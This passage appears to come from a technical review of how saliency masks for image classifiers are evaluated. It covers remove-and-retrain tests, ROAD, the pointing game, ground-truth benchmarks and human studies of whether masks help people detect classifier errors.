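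Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes the top-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images so that they are not unfamiliar to it, and measures how far the accuracy falls. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) summarizes the main objection, which is that the new network can learn the class from the shape of the removed region.

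Retraining also means that the test uses a different network from the one the mask explains. Suppose the original network recognizes dogs only by their ears, and an accurate mask removes the ears from every photograph. The new network can learn to use the noses instead, so the accuracy hardly falls and the mask gets a poor score.

ROAD, Rong and colleagues' method, reduces the leak of class information by making the removed region hard to detect. When ROAD fills in the removed pixels, rankings of explanation methods depend much less on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first. Skipping the retraining changes the results little and saves up to 99 percent of the computation. Some leakage is unavoidable, because the mask and the remaining pixels must share some information about the class if both depend on it.

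ROAD works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* points out, and its results depend on how scattered a mask is. ROAD can rebuild scattered pixels from their neighbours, so removing them may hardly lower the score even if they matter. Scattered masks have the advantage when a test instead keeps only the selected pixels. ROAD also measures the network's score on edited images, which is what the optimizer used to find the mask.

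*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* uses a stricter test. It repaints the top-ranked patches to show the network's second-choice class and counts only a change to that class as success, while ordinary tests accept a change to any class. The stricter test separated real heat maps from random ones much more clearly. On convolutional networks, the top-scoring method also changed from SmoothGrad to either Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late layer by their gradients, or FullGrad, a related method. SmoothGrad's maps are scattered, so its success on ordinary tests may have come partly from producing unnatural images.

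### The pointing game and object outlines

Before these measures became common, many papers relied on the pointing game, which measures how often the highest point of a map lies on the object. The table gives the percentage of hits reported in the two main papers on optimized masks.

| Photographs and network | Image centre | Optimized mask | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, GoogLeNet (2017) | 27.9 | 37.5 | **51.0** (contrastive excitation backpropagation) |
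| COCO, VGG16 (2019) | 27.8 | 51.5 | **54.2** (Grad-CAM) |
| PASCAL VOC, VGG16 (2019) | 69.6 | **88.0** | 86.9 (RISE) |

The 2017 masks scored 37.5 percent and extremal perturbations scored 51.5 percent, but the difference doesn't measure progress because the two papers used different networks and different sets of COCO photographs. The 2017 masks also came from deletion, while the later ones came from preservation. In the 2017 comparison, even sliding a soft-edged blurred disc across the image scored 45.4 percent, well above the optimized mask.

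An extremal mask also has no single highest point, because its selected pixels all have values near 1. Fong and colleagues therefore summed masks of four different areas and blurred the sum, using smaller areas for COCO, whose objects are smaller. The result depends on the summing and blurring as well as on the masks.

The more basic problem is that a mask can match an object's outline without being faithful to the network. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, an accurate mask marks the snow, and the pointing game scores it as a miss. But a method that outlined the dog without using the network would score a hit.

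In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used the detector PoolNet as a control. PoolNet outlines the most noticeable object in a photograph and has no access to the classifier.

Benchmarks with known ground truth try to avoid this problem, but for images they often succeed only partly. *XAI-Units* (2025) supplies hand-built models for its tabular tests, so the relevant inputs are known exactly. For images, it uses a trained network and measures how much of the attribution falls on the shape being classified or within a few pixels of its edge. The network may have learned to use only one corner of the shape, in which case a correct explanation would not highlight the rest.

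*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) adds objects, such as a dog, to images and checks only whether methods give less credit to features that matter less to the model. For optimized masks, the clearest ground truth comes from time series, where Crabbé and van der Schaar wrote the function themselves. An equally clear test would be possible with an image classifier whose weights are set by hand, for example one that responds only to a red square.

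### Whether masks help people

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice a classifier's mistakes. They showed 320 lay participants photographs with ResNet-34's label and confidence, and asked them whether each label was right. Most participants also saw one kind of explanation. One group saw optimized masks, which were extremal perturbations at 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 percent of the image, combined into one heat map. Another group saw the three most similar training images of the predicted class. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

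| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | **61.7** |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Confidence and PoolNet outline | 72.1 | **61.7** |
| Confidence and three similar images | **76.1** | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, extremal perturbation was not significantly better than Grad-CAM or PoolNet, even though PoolNet's outlines contain no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, people who saw the optimized masks did significantly worse than those who saw only the classifier's confidence.

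Two thirds of the test images had wrong labels, half of those because of adversarial changes. If each participant saw about the same mix, always answering "wrong" would have been about 67 percent accurate, better than any group did on dog breeds. Most kinds of explanation made people more willing to accept the label, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur, the results were better. Accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence threshold, without a human, was 80.8 percent accurate. People who saw only the confidence reached 84.8 percent, and those who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8 percent. PoolNet's outlines were among the heat maps that helped, so part of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object.

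Agreement with human-drawn boxes around objects didn't predict how useful a map was, either. For extremal perturbation, the pointing game and two other measures of this agreement had almost no correlation with people's accuracy (between −0.12 and 0.07).

This study shows that a mask in this form is a poor tool for helping people catch errors, but it doesn't show that the masks were unfaithful. A mask for a wrong label marks whatever best supports that label, so an accurate mask may make the mistake more convincing. Each mask is also meant to mark a region that is enough for the prediction, and merging four masks into one heat map hides this.

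Newer studies barely cover optimized masks. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps by how well they explained the decision and how much trust they inspired. A persuasive but wrong map could score well on both. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) warns against relying on simple satisfaction questionnaires and recommends extra questions that help verify the answers. Its own study redrew the maps from different methods in a uniform style, which would matter when comparing a sharp mask with a diffuse heat map.

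*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a more demanding design. Participants study five examples and then predict the classifier's answers on seven new images. A control group sees maps of what naturally attracts the eye, which are unrelated to the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's answers worse than people who saw no explanation. A natural version of this task for optimized masks would ask people to predict the network's answer after the marked region is removed, since a deletion mask is meant to show the effect of that removal.
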